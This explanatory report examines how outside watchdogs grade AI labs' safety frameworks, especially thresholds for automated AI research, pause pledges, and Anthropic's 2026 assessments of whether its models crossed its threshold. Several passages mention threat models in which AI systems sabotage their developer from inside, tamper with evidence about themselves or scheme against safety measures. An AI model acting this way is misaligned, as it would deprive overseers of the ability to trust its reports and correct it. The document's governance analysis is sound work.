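# How outside watchdogs rate AI labs' commitments on automated AI research, and whether the labs keep them

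## What the labs promised about AI that does AI research

Several of the companies that build the most capable AI models have published safety frameworks, policies that set out how a company tests its models for catastrophic risks, limits those risks and decides whether to go ahead. The best known are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. They cover familiar dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, but also a model's ability to do AI research, which includes writing code, running experiments and training the next models. Each of these three companies has named a level of that ability, the AI research and development (R&D) threshold, at which it calls for stronger safeguards. Some have also promised to stop training or releasing a model if the safeguards were not ready.

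The companies wrote these policies and can rewrite them, so outsiders have begun grading them. Zach Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch, an online scorecard, in 2024 and maintained it alone until September 2025. He scored what companies did about extreme risks, from testing their models to guarding them against theft. SaferAI, a French nonprofit that issued its first ratings in October 2024, assesses whether the frameworks themselves amount to sound risk management. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, began its own report card in December 2024. In the fourth edition, *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of seven outside experts grades nine companies on six subjects, including safety frameworks.

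### Why AI research counts as a danger of its own

A model that speeds up AI research can be dangerous without harming anybody directly, because it can leave less time to prepare for other threats. Suppose a company needs a year to build good defences against people who want its models' help with a bioweapon. At the usual pace of progress, it can start when the first warning signs appear and finish in time. If AI systems doing research around the clock cut the gap between those signs and a dangerous model to three months, the defences arrive nine months late. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) warns that new capabilities and risks, including loss of human control of the system, could emerge faster than the company's oversight practices can identify and mitigate them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) similarly argues that faster AI research alone could make every other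 threat on its list develop very quickly.

Theft is a further concern. A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. If the model can do a research engineer's job, a thief could use it as a research staff to develop a stronger model, with none of the original company's safeguards. That makes it much more valuable to a rival or a hostile state than a chatbot would be.

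When Anthropic narrowed its security standard in May 2025, it explained that its threat models for the lower of its two AI research thresholds involved AI systems sabotaging the company from the inside, and generally did not depend on stolen model weights. A model that writes training code and runs safety tests could shape its successors and tamper with the evidence about itself. Anthropic now advises that once models do much of the research behind a risk assessment, analysts should consider whether a model has manipulated the key evidence.

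These dangers can all begin before any customer uses the model, so a rule that only governs public release would miss them. Acceleration is also hard to address with a policy that works model by model, because it involves a company's whole research effort. Anthropic seems to agree. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that, in its October roadmap, the company suggests that policies against dangerous deployments may need a companion policy on the speed of research.

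### The if-then form and where it came from

A safety framework is a conditional promise. The company names a capability threshold, tests whether its models have reached it, and says in advance which safeguard it will require if they have. It promises to halt if that safeguard is missing. For example, if a model can give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, OpenAI requires tight security around the model and protections against misuse before releasing it.

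This kind of policy is attractive because people can sign it without agreeing on whether or when dangerous models will arrive. Sceptics and pessimists can both accept it, since it requires little until a test comes back positive. But the promise works only if someone can tell that a model has crossed the threshold, the company knows what the safeguard is, and its leaders are willing to stop.

Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the company defined capability levels, set required protections for each (the AI Safety Levels, or ASLs), and committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

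Later in May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. They agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define the point at which a severe risk would become intolerable unless they mitigated it. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below that point. The commitments do not list particular capabilities, so each company could decide whether to include AI research in its framework. Z.ai, which signed under its earlier name Zhipu AI, still had not published a framework when the Future of Life Institute collected its evidence in mid-2026. According to GovAI, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act are among the laws that build on the companies' frameworks.

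Anthropic added AI research to its policy in October 2024. The 2023 version had covered autonomous replication, meaning a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running without human help. The 2024 version downgraded that to a checkpoint that prompts further testing, and added a threshold for AI systems that can significantly advance AI development. Anthropic said such systems could bring advances too fast to evaluate, and might be an early warning of models able to automate research in other fields. In March 2025, it split the threshold in two, with one level for automating the work of an entry-level researcher and a higher one for dramatically accelerating progress. OpenAI made a comparable change a month later, when it separated self-improvement from a broader category it had called model autonomy.

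### What each company now requires

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and by 8 July the policy had reached version 3.4. It now has a single AI R&D threshold, which can be met in two ways. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The second is that AI progress has doubled in speed, or soon will, for reasons that plausibly involve automated research. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told US securities regulators that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on what it expects from future models and said it was still evaluating the implications.

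The policy does contain a list of what Anthropic will do at this point:

- Complete ambitious "moonshot" research projects aimed at security against the best-resourced attackers in the world.
- Reach what it calls an "eyes on everything" state, in which it logs all critical AI development work and has AI search the logs for security threats, for worrying behaviour by staff or by AI systems, and for training that departs from the published principles for its models.
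- Assess its models' behaviour and tendencies systematically, partly by examining their internal workings and partly by having testers try to fool its auditing methods.
- Get better at finding jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) than all the outsiders in its bug bounty programmes put together.
- Publish risk reports on the state of all this, with at least one disinterested outside reviewer.

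A more demanding set of recommendations for the whole industry accompanies the list. Under these recommendations, a developer should make a strong argument that no user, even one backed by a leading state, could cause a catastrophe by misusing or stealing its models. It should make the same argument about malicious insiders, including the chief executive, and show that its models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm on their own. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

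It is unclear how much the threshold triggers. Most of the list summarises plans from Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose items the company describes as public goals, not hard commitments. Attaching these plans to a threshold promises little if Anthropic was going to carry them out anyway, and some were under way long before November. Anthropic had launched the moonshot projects by April 2026. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it completed the jailbreak goal on 6 October, though the goal as written covered only the filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons.

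Two of Anthropic's duties depend on the threshold. First, if a risk report covers models past the threshold and the public version leaves out too much for a reader to judge the conclusions, Anthropic must give a nearly complete version to an outside reviewer who has no financial interest in the company and will publish an assessment. Second, Anthropic will delay development and deployment as needed in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model past the threshold, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at this level can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections match theirs. In other situations, it says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause.

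OpenAI uses two levels of self-improvement capability. A model reaches High when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. The only specific requirement at that level is security controls that meet OpenAI's High standard. For models that reach High in cybersecurity, OpenAI also requires safeguards against misuse before release, and safeguards against a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, before large-scale use inside the company. OpenAI treats High self-improvement mainly as a milestone by which it should have made significant progress on the safety research and security it will need later. It seems doubtful that security alone is enough at that stage if the danger lies in what models do inside the company. OpenAI does list a report on misalignment safeguards,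 for any model at High or above, as a potential response to models that can act on their own over long periods.

The Critical level means fully automated AI research. OpenAI would recognise it by either a superhuman AI research scientist or a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. At that level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post, pointed out that OpenAI had specified none when it published the framework. Because OpenAI writes the specification, it has considerable say over how long a halt would last.

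This version dates from April 2025. OpenAI (2026) still called it the foundation of its approach in May 2026, when it published a separate document on Californian and European rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, announced the company's first model at a Critical level, in cybersecurity and not in self-improvement. Two weeks earlier, in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company committed to extending the framework to cover training as well as deployment.

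Google DeepMind also has two levels, and its commitments for them are mostly about security. At the acceleration level, the use of AI has substantially sped up AI progress compared with the past. At the automation level, a model could do the whole job of any Google team that works on improving AI, at about the same cost. Google DeepMind pairs acceleration with security level 3 (SL3) and automation with SL4, on a five-level scale from RAND, an American research institute. SL3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders, while SL4 should withstand the routine operations of the most capable state hackers. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry call for roughly SL4 for both acceleration and full automation. The Future of Life Institute credits Google DeepMind with extending its framework to misalignment and to models in internal use, but adds that outsiders cannot tell which body in the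 company could halt a deployment independently of the executives.

Meta's original framework, from February 2025, covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. The Future of Life Institute now notes that Meta has provisions on loss of control, the situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Automated research is one way this could happen, but a rule about loss of control is not a threshold for research ability. The institute lists Meta's provisions among the industry's constructive attempts, but its panel judged those attempts "entirely inadequate" as a group.

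xAI is further behind. It has a framework, but the institute found no data on AI research ability in its evaluations, and no procedure that connects a crossed threshold with a decision about release. Without a measurement the "if" has no content, and without the procedure the "then" has none either.

### A safeguard due and a pledge to pause

The watchdogs judge two kinds of promise. A company may promise to have a certain safeguard in place when its models reach a threshold. It may also make a pause pledge, a promise to stop training or deploying if the safeguard is not there. Anthropic's 2023 policy combined the two, so that the threat of a halt gave the company a reason to get the safeguards ready.

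The labs' commitments have since diverged. OpenAI pledges to pause at its Critical level for self-improvement but has published no safeguard for that level. Anthropic has a fairly detailed list of practices, but its promise to delay binds only in certain competitive situations. A competitor clause in OpenAI's pledge also lets it lower its own requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, overall risk does not rise meaningfully, and OpenAI stays more protective than the rival.

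The pause pledge is a much bigger commitment than the promise to log research activity. Logging costs money, but a company that pauses may fall behind its competitors, and Anthropic argues that if a careful developer pauses alone, the least careful ones could set the pace. Graders can read either promise as soon as a company publishes it, but they can't tell whether the company keeps it until a model reaches the threshold. Anthropic's announcement that it had met its own threshold came more than a year after Stein-Perlman stopped updating AI Lab Watch and four months after the latest Index.

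## How the three watchdogs turn a policy into a score

The three watchdogs rely on much the same public record, but AI Lab Watch scored companies' conduct, SaferAI scores the wording of their policies, and the AI Safety Index averages expert opinion on both. An AI R&D threshold or a pause pledge counts for only a small part of each total score, so a company can rank first without a strong policy on automated research.

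### Scoring what companies do

For AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman listed actions that he thought companies should take to avert an AI catastrophe, looked for public information on whether they were taking them, and gave each company a percentage. He sorted his criteria into seven categories. He weighted these by their current importance for safety and by how much the criteria could reveal. AI Lab Watch (2025) had these scores for the top three companies on 13 July 2025:

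| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% |
| Preparation for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% |
| Sharing information about risks | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% |
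| **Total** | 100% | 27% | 21% | 17% |

Meta followed with 5%, xAI and Microsoft with 3% each, and DeepSeek with 1%. "Scheming" here means that a model pretends to share its developers' aims while undermining safety measures to gain power.

Anthropic's total is the weighted sum of its column:

0.27×44 + 0.21×3 + 0.14×68 + 0.12×12 + 0.12×3 + 0.08×35 + 0.06×14 ≈ 27

Risk assessment and safety research supply about 21 of those 27 points. Extreme security is the category most closely tied to automated research. It covers whether a company is preparing to be able to protect its model weights and code from the world's most capable hacking institutions by the time AI massively boosts research. Anthropic's 3% in that category adds about a third of a point to its total, so its published score would still have been 27% if it had done nothing on security.

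Scheming prevention also matters for automated research, since Stein-Perlman was especially concerned about models that companies use internally. No company scored above 8% on it. Combining these two categories at their original weights gives Google DeepMind about 7%, Anthropic 3% and OpenAI 1%, so Anthropic loses its lead. None of the seven categories has a separate score for an AI R&D threshold or a pause pledge.

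Stein-Perlman did not put much faith in his own numbers. On the site, he calls the weights and the scores on particular criteria "largely judgment calls" and adds, "I endorse the words more than the numbers." In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, a forum post announcing a rebuilt version of the site, he wrote that he mostly saw the site as a collection of information. One reader asked why it then had so many numbers. Another said it was silly to base a score on guesswork and asked what 100%, 50% or 37% would mean.

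The defence in the discussion was that the numbers were much better than nothing or any existing substitute. That seems a reasonable case for publishing them, but it leaves the second reader's question open. The ranking of the top three, at least, does not depend on the weights he chose. With all seven categories weighted equally, Anthropic would get 26%, Google DeepMind 20% and OpenAI 15%. Small gaps, such as 3% versus 5% on security, probably mean very little. The low scores across all the companies are more informative.

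### Scoring what companies write

SaferAI now rates only the labs' frameworks, not their conduct. In July 2025, it gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) describes the method in full and applies it to twelve companies. The same five scored 34%, 33%, 21%, 20% and 16%. SaferAI updated its ratings again in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute.

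The method borrows from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It has four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

- Risk identification: does the company search systematically for dangers, including ones that nobody has listed yet?
- Risk analysis and evaluation: has it said how much risk it will accept, and turned that into thresholds with matching safeguards?
- Risk treatment: what are the safeguards, and how will the company check that they keep working?
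- Risk governance: who makes the decisions, who can challenge them, and who audits the process?

These headings cover 65 weighted criteria. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it never mentions, 50% if it covers it moderately well but with important gaps, and 100% if its coverage is exemplary. Firm commitments such as "we will" score higher than discretionary language such as "we may consider". Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others checked it. Anthropic's dimension scores were 26%, 21%, 41% and 49%, which average to 34%.

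SaferAI's standard is deliberately aspirational, so Anthropic's 34% does not mean it has done a third of what is currently possible. For a more practical comparison, Stelling and colleagues combined the best score that any company had achieved on each criterion. A company that matched all of these scores would get 54%, three times the median of 18%. This is good evidence that companies could promise more than they do, but weaker evidence that one company could deliver it all, because sixteen of the best scores came only from companies outside the five leading developers. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that those companies may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to implement them.

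Unlike AI Lab Watch, SaferAI has a criterion for pause pledges. It asks whether a company has a policy to put development on hold when it cannot achieve the required safeguards. The criterion makes up 20% of a subsection, which makes up 65% of risk analysis and evaluation, which is a quarter of the total:

0.20 × 0.65 × 0.25 ≈ 3%

Anthropic got 50% on this criterion, so its pledge was worth about 1.6 of its 34 points. Without the pledge, its score would have dropped only slightly, but enough to lose its narrow lead over OpenAI. The paper graded Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which predates the February 2026 rewrite.

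The criterion covers pauses for any kind of risk, so even this score does not isolate AI research. Another criterion, on which dangers a framework covers, lists automated AI research, but alongside weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation.

The pause scores also show how coarse the scale can be. OpenAI and xAI both got 50%. OpenAI committed to halt development at its Critical thresholds, but lost marks because it did not address withdrawing a model already in use. xAI said that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". xAI's score is hard to reconcile with the rule that discretionary language scores lower, and the paper itself calls the commitment heavily hedged. Readers can see the problem because SaferAI publishes the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores.

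Google DeepMind objected that SaferAI's ratings did not take all of the company's safety efforts into account, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). SaferAI leaves some out deliberately, arguing that a framework is a lasting commitment, whereas a research paper may describe something the company did once. It also argues that counting every publication would favour companies that publish a lot.

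However, SaferAI counted all public documents in its first round, in October 2024, when Google DeepMind scored twice as high as Meta. Meta was ahead by July 2025. The reversal may partly reflect the change in what SaferAI counted, although Semafor described the two rounds as the same analysis. The texts also differ. Stelling and colleagues credit Meta with clearer commitments on working out how a model could cause harm and on monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind relies more on phrases that leave it discretion.

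SaferAI does not claim to measure whether the policies are good. A company could set a threshold too high to catch a dangerous model and still score well for having defined it. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, which came third with 24%. That is an awkward position for a grader, though the paper discloses it.

### Averaging expert opinion

The AI Safety Index covers the most topics and has the least mechanical scoring. For the July 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. It used company documents, press reports and safety benchmark results, and sent the companies a 35-question survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied.

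The seven reviewers then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best. The institute set no weights for the indicators within a domain, so each reviewer decided what mattered most. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades to score each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get an overall score. An A is worth 4 points, a B 3, a C 2 and a D 1, with pluses and minuses in between.

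| Edition | Companies graded | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 6 | C | D+ | D+ |
| July 2025 | 7 | C+ | C | C- |
| December 2025 | 8 | C+ | C+ | C |
| July 2026 | 9 | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) |

Letter grades exaggerate some of the changes. A C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI missed it by 0.02 in July 2026. Small drops are also harder to interpret because the institute had added two indicators since the previous edition, one on serious safety incidents and one on military use. The overall pattern has changed less. Kulp reported in *It's 'kind of jarring'* (2025) that few grades in the December 2025 edition rose above a C. No company has yet earned an overall B.

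The Index has no separate grade for automated AI research. It covers tests of a model's research ability under risk assessment, thresholds and pause pledges under safety frameworks, and controls on models used inside the company under existential safety. Each domain counts for a sixth of the overall score. If the panel had given Anthropic an F instead of a B- for its safety framework, the company's overall score would have fallen to about 2.2, which is still a C.

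The panel objected to weakened pause pledges in the latest edition, but the grades do not show how many points any lab lost as a result. Reviewers' individual grades are confidential, so readers cannot tell whether the reviewers agreed or their grades varied widely around the average.

Discretion can also produce odd results. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D- for safety frameworks, although neither has published one. The institute says their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation. That may be a sensible way to treat companies under different legal systems, but it means a safety framework grade doesn't always measure a company's own promises.

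### How independent the ratings are

All three watchdogs ranked Anthropic first in July 2025, but their findings were not fully independent. The Future of Life Institute takes its safety framework indicators from SaferAI and draws on SaferAI's evidence, though its own reviewers assign the grades. For existential safety, it uses AI Lab Watch's record of companies' published safety research and adds newer work and more companies. An evidence sheet for its July 2025 edition (Future of Life Institute, 2025) also contained percentage scores on weighted criteria laid out like SaferAI's, including 28% for Anthropic and 33% for Meta on risk identification.

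The watchdogs still disagree, even when they draw on shared evidence. Stein-Perlman scored Google DeepMind far above Meta, and the Index has also placed it higher, while SaferAI had Meta slightly ahead. Stelling and colleagues attribute this to SaferAI's focus on explicit commitments, since the other two also consider things like research output. SaferAI's criterion scores are probably the best guide to what a company has promised. AI Lab Watch was better on whether companies were preparing, but its scores are now more than a year old.

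The institute also has a stake in the debate. One of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed the October 2025 Superintelligence Statement, which the institute organised. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable. A company that thinks careful development is safer than a ban can therefore lose marks for disagreeing with the institute. Another indicator rewards companies for answering the institute's survey. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) quotes the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, as saying in the press release that "AI companies are sprinting toward a cliff."

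These two indicators probably have little effect on the totals. They are among ten in the information sharing domain, so with equal weights each would be worth less than 2% of the overall score. The institute leaves the grading to outsiders and says it chose them for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, but some hold strong public positions. Sneha Revanur runs Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation, and David Krueger called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous" in a comment that the Future of Life Institute published with the results. Their grades may still be right, but a panel with more sceptics of catastrophic risk might well have graded differently.

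Companies that release their model weights openly have a different reason to complain. AI Lab Watch scored the protection of weights against theft, and its misuse category covered models that customers use through the developer's servers. The Index has an indicator for preventing users from removing a model's safeguards through further training. A developer can do little about any of these once anyone can download the model. An early reader of AI Lab Watch objected that it seemed to penalise open release, even though open release was not clearly bad.

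The objection has some force for weaker models but much less for a model near an AI R&D threshold, because publishing the weights gives up the security that several frameworks require at that point. Openness also does not explain most of Mistral's result. The French developer, known for its open models, came last in July 2026 with a score of 0.33. It promised at Seoul to publish a safety framework and has not done so. It did not answer the survey either, and the panel failed it in five of the six domains.

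### What public documents leave out

Perhaps the most serious limitation is that all three watchdogs depend heavily on what companies choose to disclose. The institute says it cannot independently verify companies' claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. It does not grade how much companies invest in protecting their model weights, because companies rarely disclose this spending. Yet security is the main safeguard that OpenAI and Google DeepMind attach to their AI R&D thresholds, so the Index largely does not measure whether that safeguard is in place.

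SaferAI will score a company too low if it has strong internal practices but a short framework, and too high if it writes detailed promises and breaks them. For the second case, Stelling and colleagues cite xAI, which released Grok 4 without the accompanying safety report after committing to share evaluation results. They argue that companies should document their internal practices publicly anyway, and that any legal exposure this creates is part of the accountability a framework is meant to provide.

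Independent audits could help tell the two kinds of company apart. Anthropic's May 2025 policy promised an outside review about once a year, and SaferAI gave that promise a score of 75%. The review would check only whether Anthropic had followed its procedures, not whether the procedures worked. None of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

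It is also unclear whether outsiders are ready to do more. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with third-party evaluators, amid doubts about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence. The institute's latest survey asks companies about their financial and governance ties to the evaluators they use. SaferAI's method cannot check whether an auditor has the expertise and independence to do the audit properly, so a company can score well by promising an audit and then hire an unsuitable auditor.

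## Whether anyone can tell when an AI research threshold is crossed

A company's promises about automated research take effect only once somebody decides that its models have crossed the AI R&D threshold. Anthropic's definition of that threshold has changed the most. In 2023 it was a test that a model could pass or fail, and it now depends on an estimate of how fast AI is improving. The current definition is closer to the danger that worries Anthropic, but much harder to check.

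### From a test score to the pace of progress

Anthropic's first policy had no threshold specifically for AI research. The closest was its threshold for autonomous replication, which a model would reach by succeeding more than 50% of the time on tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. A test like this is fairly easy to run, but a model could pass it without speeding up AI research much.

In October 2024, Anthropic kept tasks of this length as a checkpoint and added an AI R&D threshold, which *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) quotes and criticises. The threshold would be reached if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, or if AI could dramatically speed up the growth of effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for gains from better algorithms and post-training methods. Anthropic defined a dramatic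 speed-up as two years of average progress in one year, with 2018 to early 2024 as the baseline.

The current wording, from July 2026, no longer mentions the entry-level researcher. For models that could replace the whole research staff, it defines a competitive cost as one within a factor of five. The alternative, a doubling of the pace of progress, has three parts:

- Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without much help from AI. The rate must also be twice the fastest it has seen, without that help, over at least three generations of models.
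- It is plausible that automated research accounts for much of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or computation.
- If the trend continues, progress seems likely to speed up even more.

The July revision clarified that Anthropic's threshold is not crossed if AI makes research much faster than it would otherwise be but other factors slow it down, so that overall progress stays level. Anthropic reasoned that there would be no strong reason to expect further acceleration in that case. It conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Under this rule, a company could come to depend heavily on AI to do its research without crossing the threshold. Anthropic has a separate threshold for misaligned models in high-stakes settings, which covers some of the danger.

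A company can avoid crossing its own threshold by redefining it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz predicts that labs will modify a threshold if a model has technically crossed it but seems harmless. Anthropic's July revision took effect a week before the date on which it assessed its models for its next risk report. That timing looks a little awkward, but Anthropic declared the threshold met four months later, so the revision did not put it out of reach for long.

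### What doubling the pace requires

Anthropic's 2024 threshold came with a number. It estimated that the computation used to train leading models had grown 4.2× a year, that better algorithms were worth another 2.8×, and that post-training improvements were worth 3×. These gains multiply:

4.2 × 2.8 × 3 ≈ 35

At 35× a year, two years of progress would multiply effective compute by 35², or about 1,200, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000. So the threshold would be met if effective compute grew about a thousandfold in one year.

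This is more demanding than it sounds. Stein-Perlman pointed out that if the growth of computation stays the same, everything else has to speed up by 2.7 times, not two. The reason is easier to see in logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. In base 10, a normal year looks like this:

log 4.2 + log (2.8 × 3) ≈ 0.62 + 0.92 ≈ 1.55

Doubling the pace means gaining 3.10 orders of magnitude in a year. Computation still supplies only 0.62, so algorithms and post-training would have to supply the other 2.48, or 2.7 times their usual 0.92. This would be a gain of about 300× in a year instead of 8.4×.

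How much faster algorithms must improve to double the pace of progress depends on how much of normal progress comes from computation. In the example in Anthropic's current policy, computation and algorithms each contribute 3× a year, for a total of 9×, so doubling the pace means 81× a year. If computation still contributes 3×, algorithms have to contribute 27×, three times their usual pace.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives a similar range of 2.5 to 3 times and works out how much extra research labour that implies. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, but was writing in a personal capacity. Researchers need time to think of ideas and computing power to test them. If both matter equally, and the supply of computing power for experiments doesn't change, finding improvements two to three times as fast takes about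 four to nine times as much labour, the square of the speedup. Cotra suggests the labour increase may now be around tenfold, because faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner.

These figures are rough, but they help explain why a company can report enormous productivity gains while its models improve only somewhat faster. Anthropic also notes in its policy that doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

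Stein-Perlman also objected that the 2024 threshold relied on effective compute, which nobody can observe directly. Anthropic would have to infer it from noisy benchmark results. He thought the baseline was uncertain too, and that 3× for post-training might be too high. At 2×, normal progress would be about 24× a year and the threshold would be about 550×, roughly half of Anthropic's figure.

He also warned that the trigger could come late. If progress is accelerating, the current pace will already exceed 1,000× a year by the time a company has observed a full year of 1,000× growth. The wording allowed for this by letting Anthropic act on a projection, but a projection leaves more to the company's judgement and gives outsiders less to check.

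### Whether the definitions got vaguer

SaferAI thought the October 2024 rewrite of Anthropic's policy was a step backwards, and cut the company's rating from 2.2 to 1.9 out of 5. It objected mainly that Anthropic had replaced precise thresholds with qualitative descriptions. The new AI R&D threshold did contain a number, but Anthropic no longer named the tests it would use. Instead, it promised to argue, when necessary, that its models were below the threshold. SaferAI argued that this made it easier to change the standard later, and said it had expected the policy to get more specific as the technology matured.

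Stein-Perlman partly agreed. He thought the policy had become vaguer and the new AI R&D threshold was much higher than the old one. But he did not think the old policy had been as precise as SaferAI suggested. It gave the 50% figure, but another passage implied that the listed tasks were only illustrations.

In the same post, Stein-Perlman accused Anthropic of misdescribing its own policy when it tested Claude 3 Opus. He believed that the threshold was 50% on the listed tasks, and that Anthropic had wrongly treated it as only a warning line. He never claimed that Claude 3 crossed the threshold. An Anthropic employee replied that the company used "yellow line" for a test score at which it could no longer rule out a dangerous ability. Another commenter compared the documents and concluded that the threshold applied to a broad class of tasks, of which Anthropic had tested five. Stein-Perlman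 withdrew the criticism, apologised and corrected it elsewhere.

The commenter did find a weakness in the test, though. With only five tasks, a model that could do 60% of such tasks would still pass two or fewer about a third of the time, so a low score is not very reassuring. Anthropic may have made up for this by counting a task as passed after one success in ten tries. The 2023 wording was the most testable that Anthropic has had, but an experienced critic still misread it.

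One defence of the rewrite in the same discussion was that its security standard, though it listed fewer specific controls, was clearer about which attackers Anthropic had to defend against and how it should check its defences. Stein-Perlman came round to this view, deciding that a company shouldn't commit to particular safeguards before it knows which will work best, though he added that strong versions of the looser approach need outside auditors. This is a good argument about safeguards, but it is weaker when applied to the threshold, because a company that chooses its defences later still needs to recognise the danger in time to build them.

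### The other labs' units

OpenAI and Google DeepMind measure different things, so their thresholds are hard to compare with Anthropic's. OpenAI's High level depends on how much a model helps each researcher. One route to its Critical level is making a generation's improvement in a fifth of the time, which is a fivefold acceleration, whereas Anthropic's threshold is twofold. If automated research made a lab's models improve three times as fast, the lab would be past Anthropic's threshold but well short of OpenAI's on that measure. OpenAI also requires the acceleration to last several months, which guards against false alarms but delays the response.

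Google DeepMind's acceleration level has no numerical threshold, so two people could agree that AI had made progress 50% faster and still disagree about whether that was "substantially" faster. Its automation level is clearer, since AI reaches it when it could do a team's whole job at a similar cost, but by then the most useful time to prepare has probably passed.

The AI Safety Index panel complained in July 2026 that the labs' thresholds are rarely quantitative. That seems right, but a number alone would not be enough. Anthropic's threshold includes a number, and the company still spent much of 2026 unsure whether it had reached the threshold.

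### What Anthropic concluded about its own models

In its February *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. The best model it covered was Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It considered a survey of Anthropic's staff weak evidence. In an updated version of its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR agreed that the risk was very low but still thought that Anthropic had not shown it.

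Staff surveys have been a recurring problem. By April, employees were reporting that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, taken literally, this would mean the company was indifferent between having its AI tools and having every technical employee work four times as fast without any AI, including in meetings and when thinking. It considers this very unlikely. Employees may well be reporting how much faster they do the tasks that AI is good at, rather than their jobs as a whole.

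Counting code has a similar problem. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code a day. It called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

By August, Anthropic was less confident. Its models were approaching the top scores on its research tests, which made the tests less useful for ruling anything out, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In the public version of its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2", and concluded that it had not met the threshold.

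The private version was less definite. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that its central estimate was just below two and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low. But the company also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR, which had access to the private report, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

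The criticism is fair, because a reader of the public version could easily conclude that Anthropic was well below the threshold, when its own estimate was almost at it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

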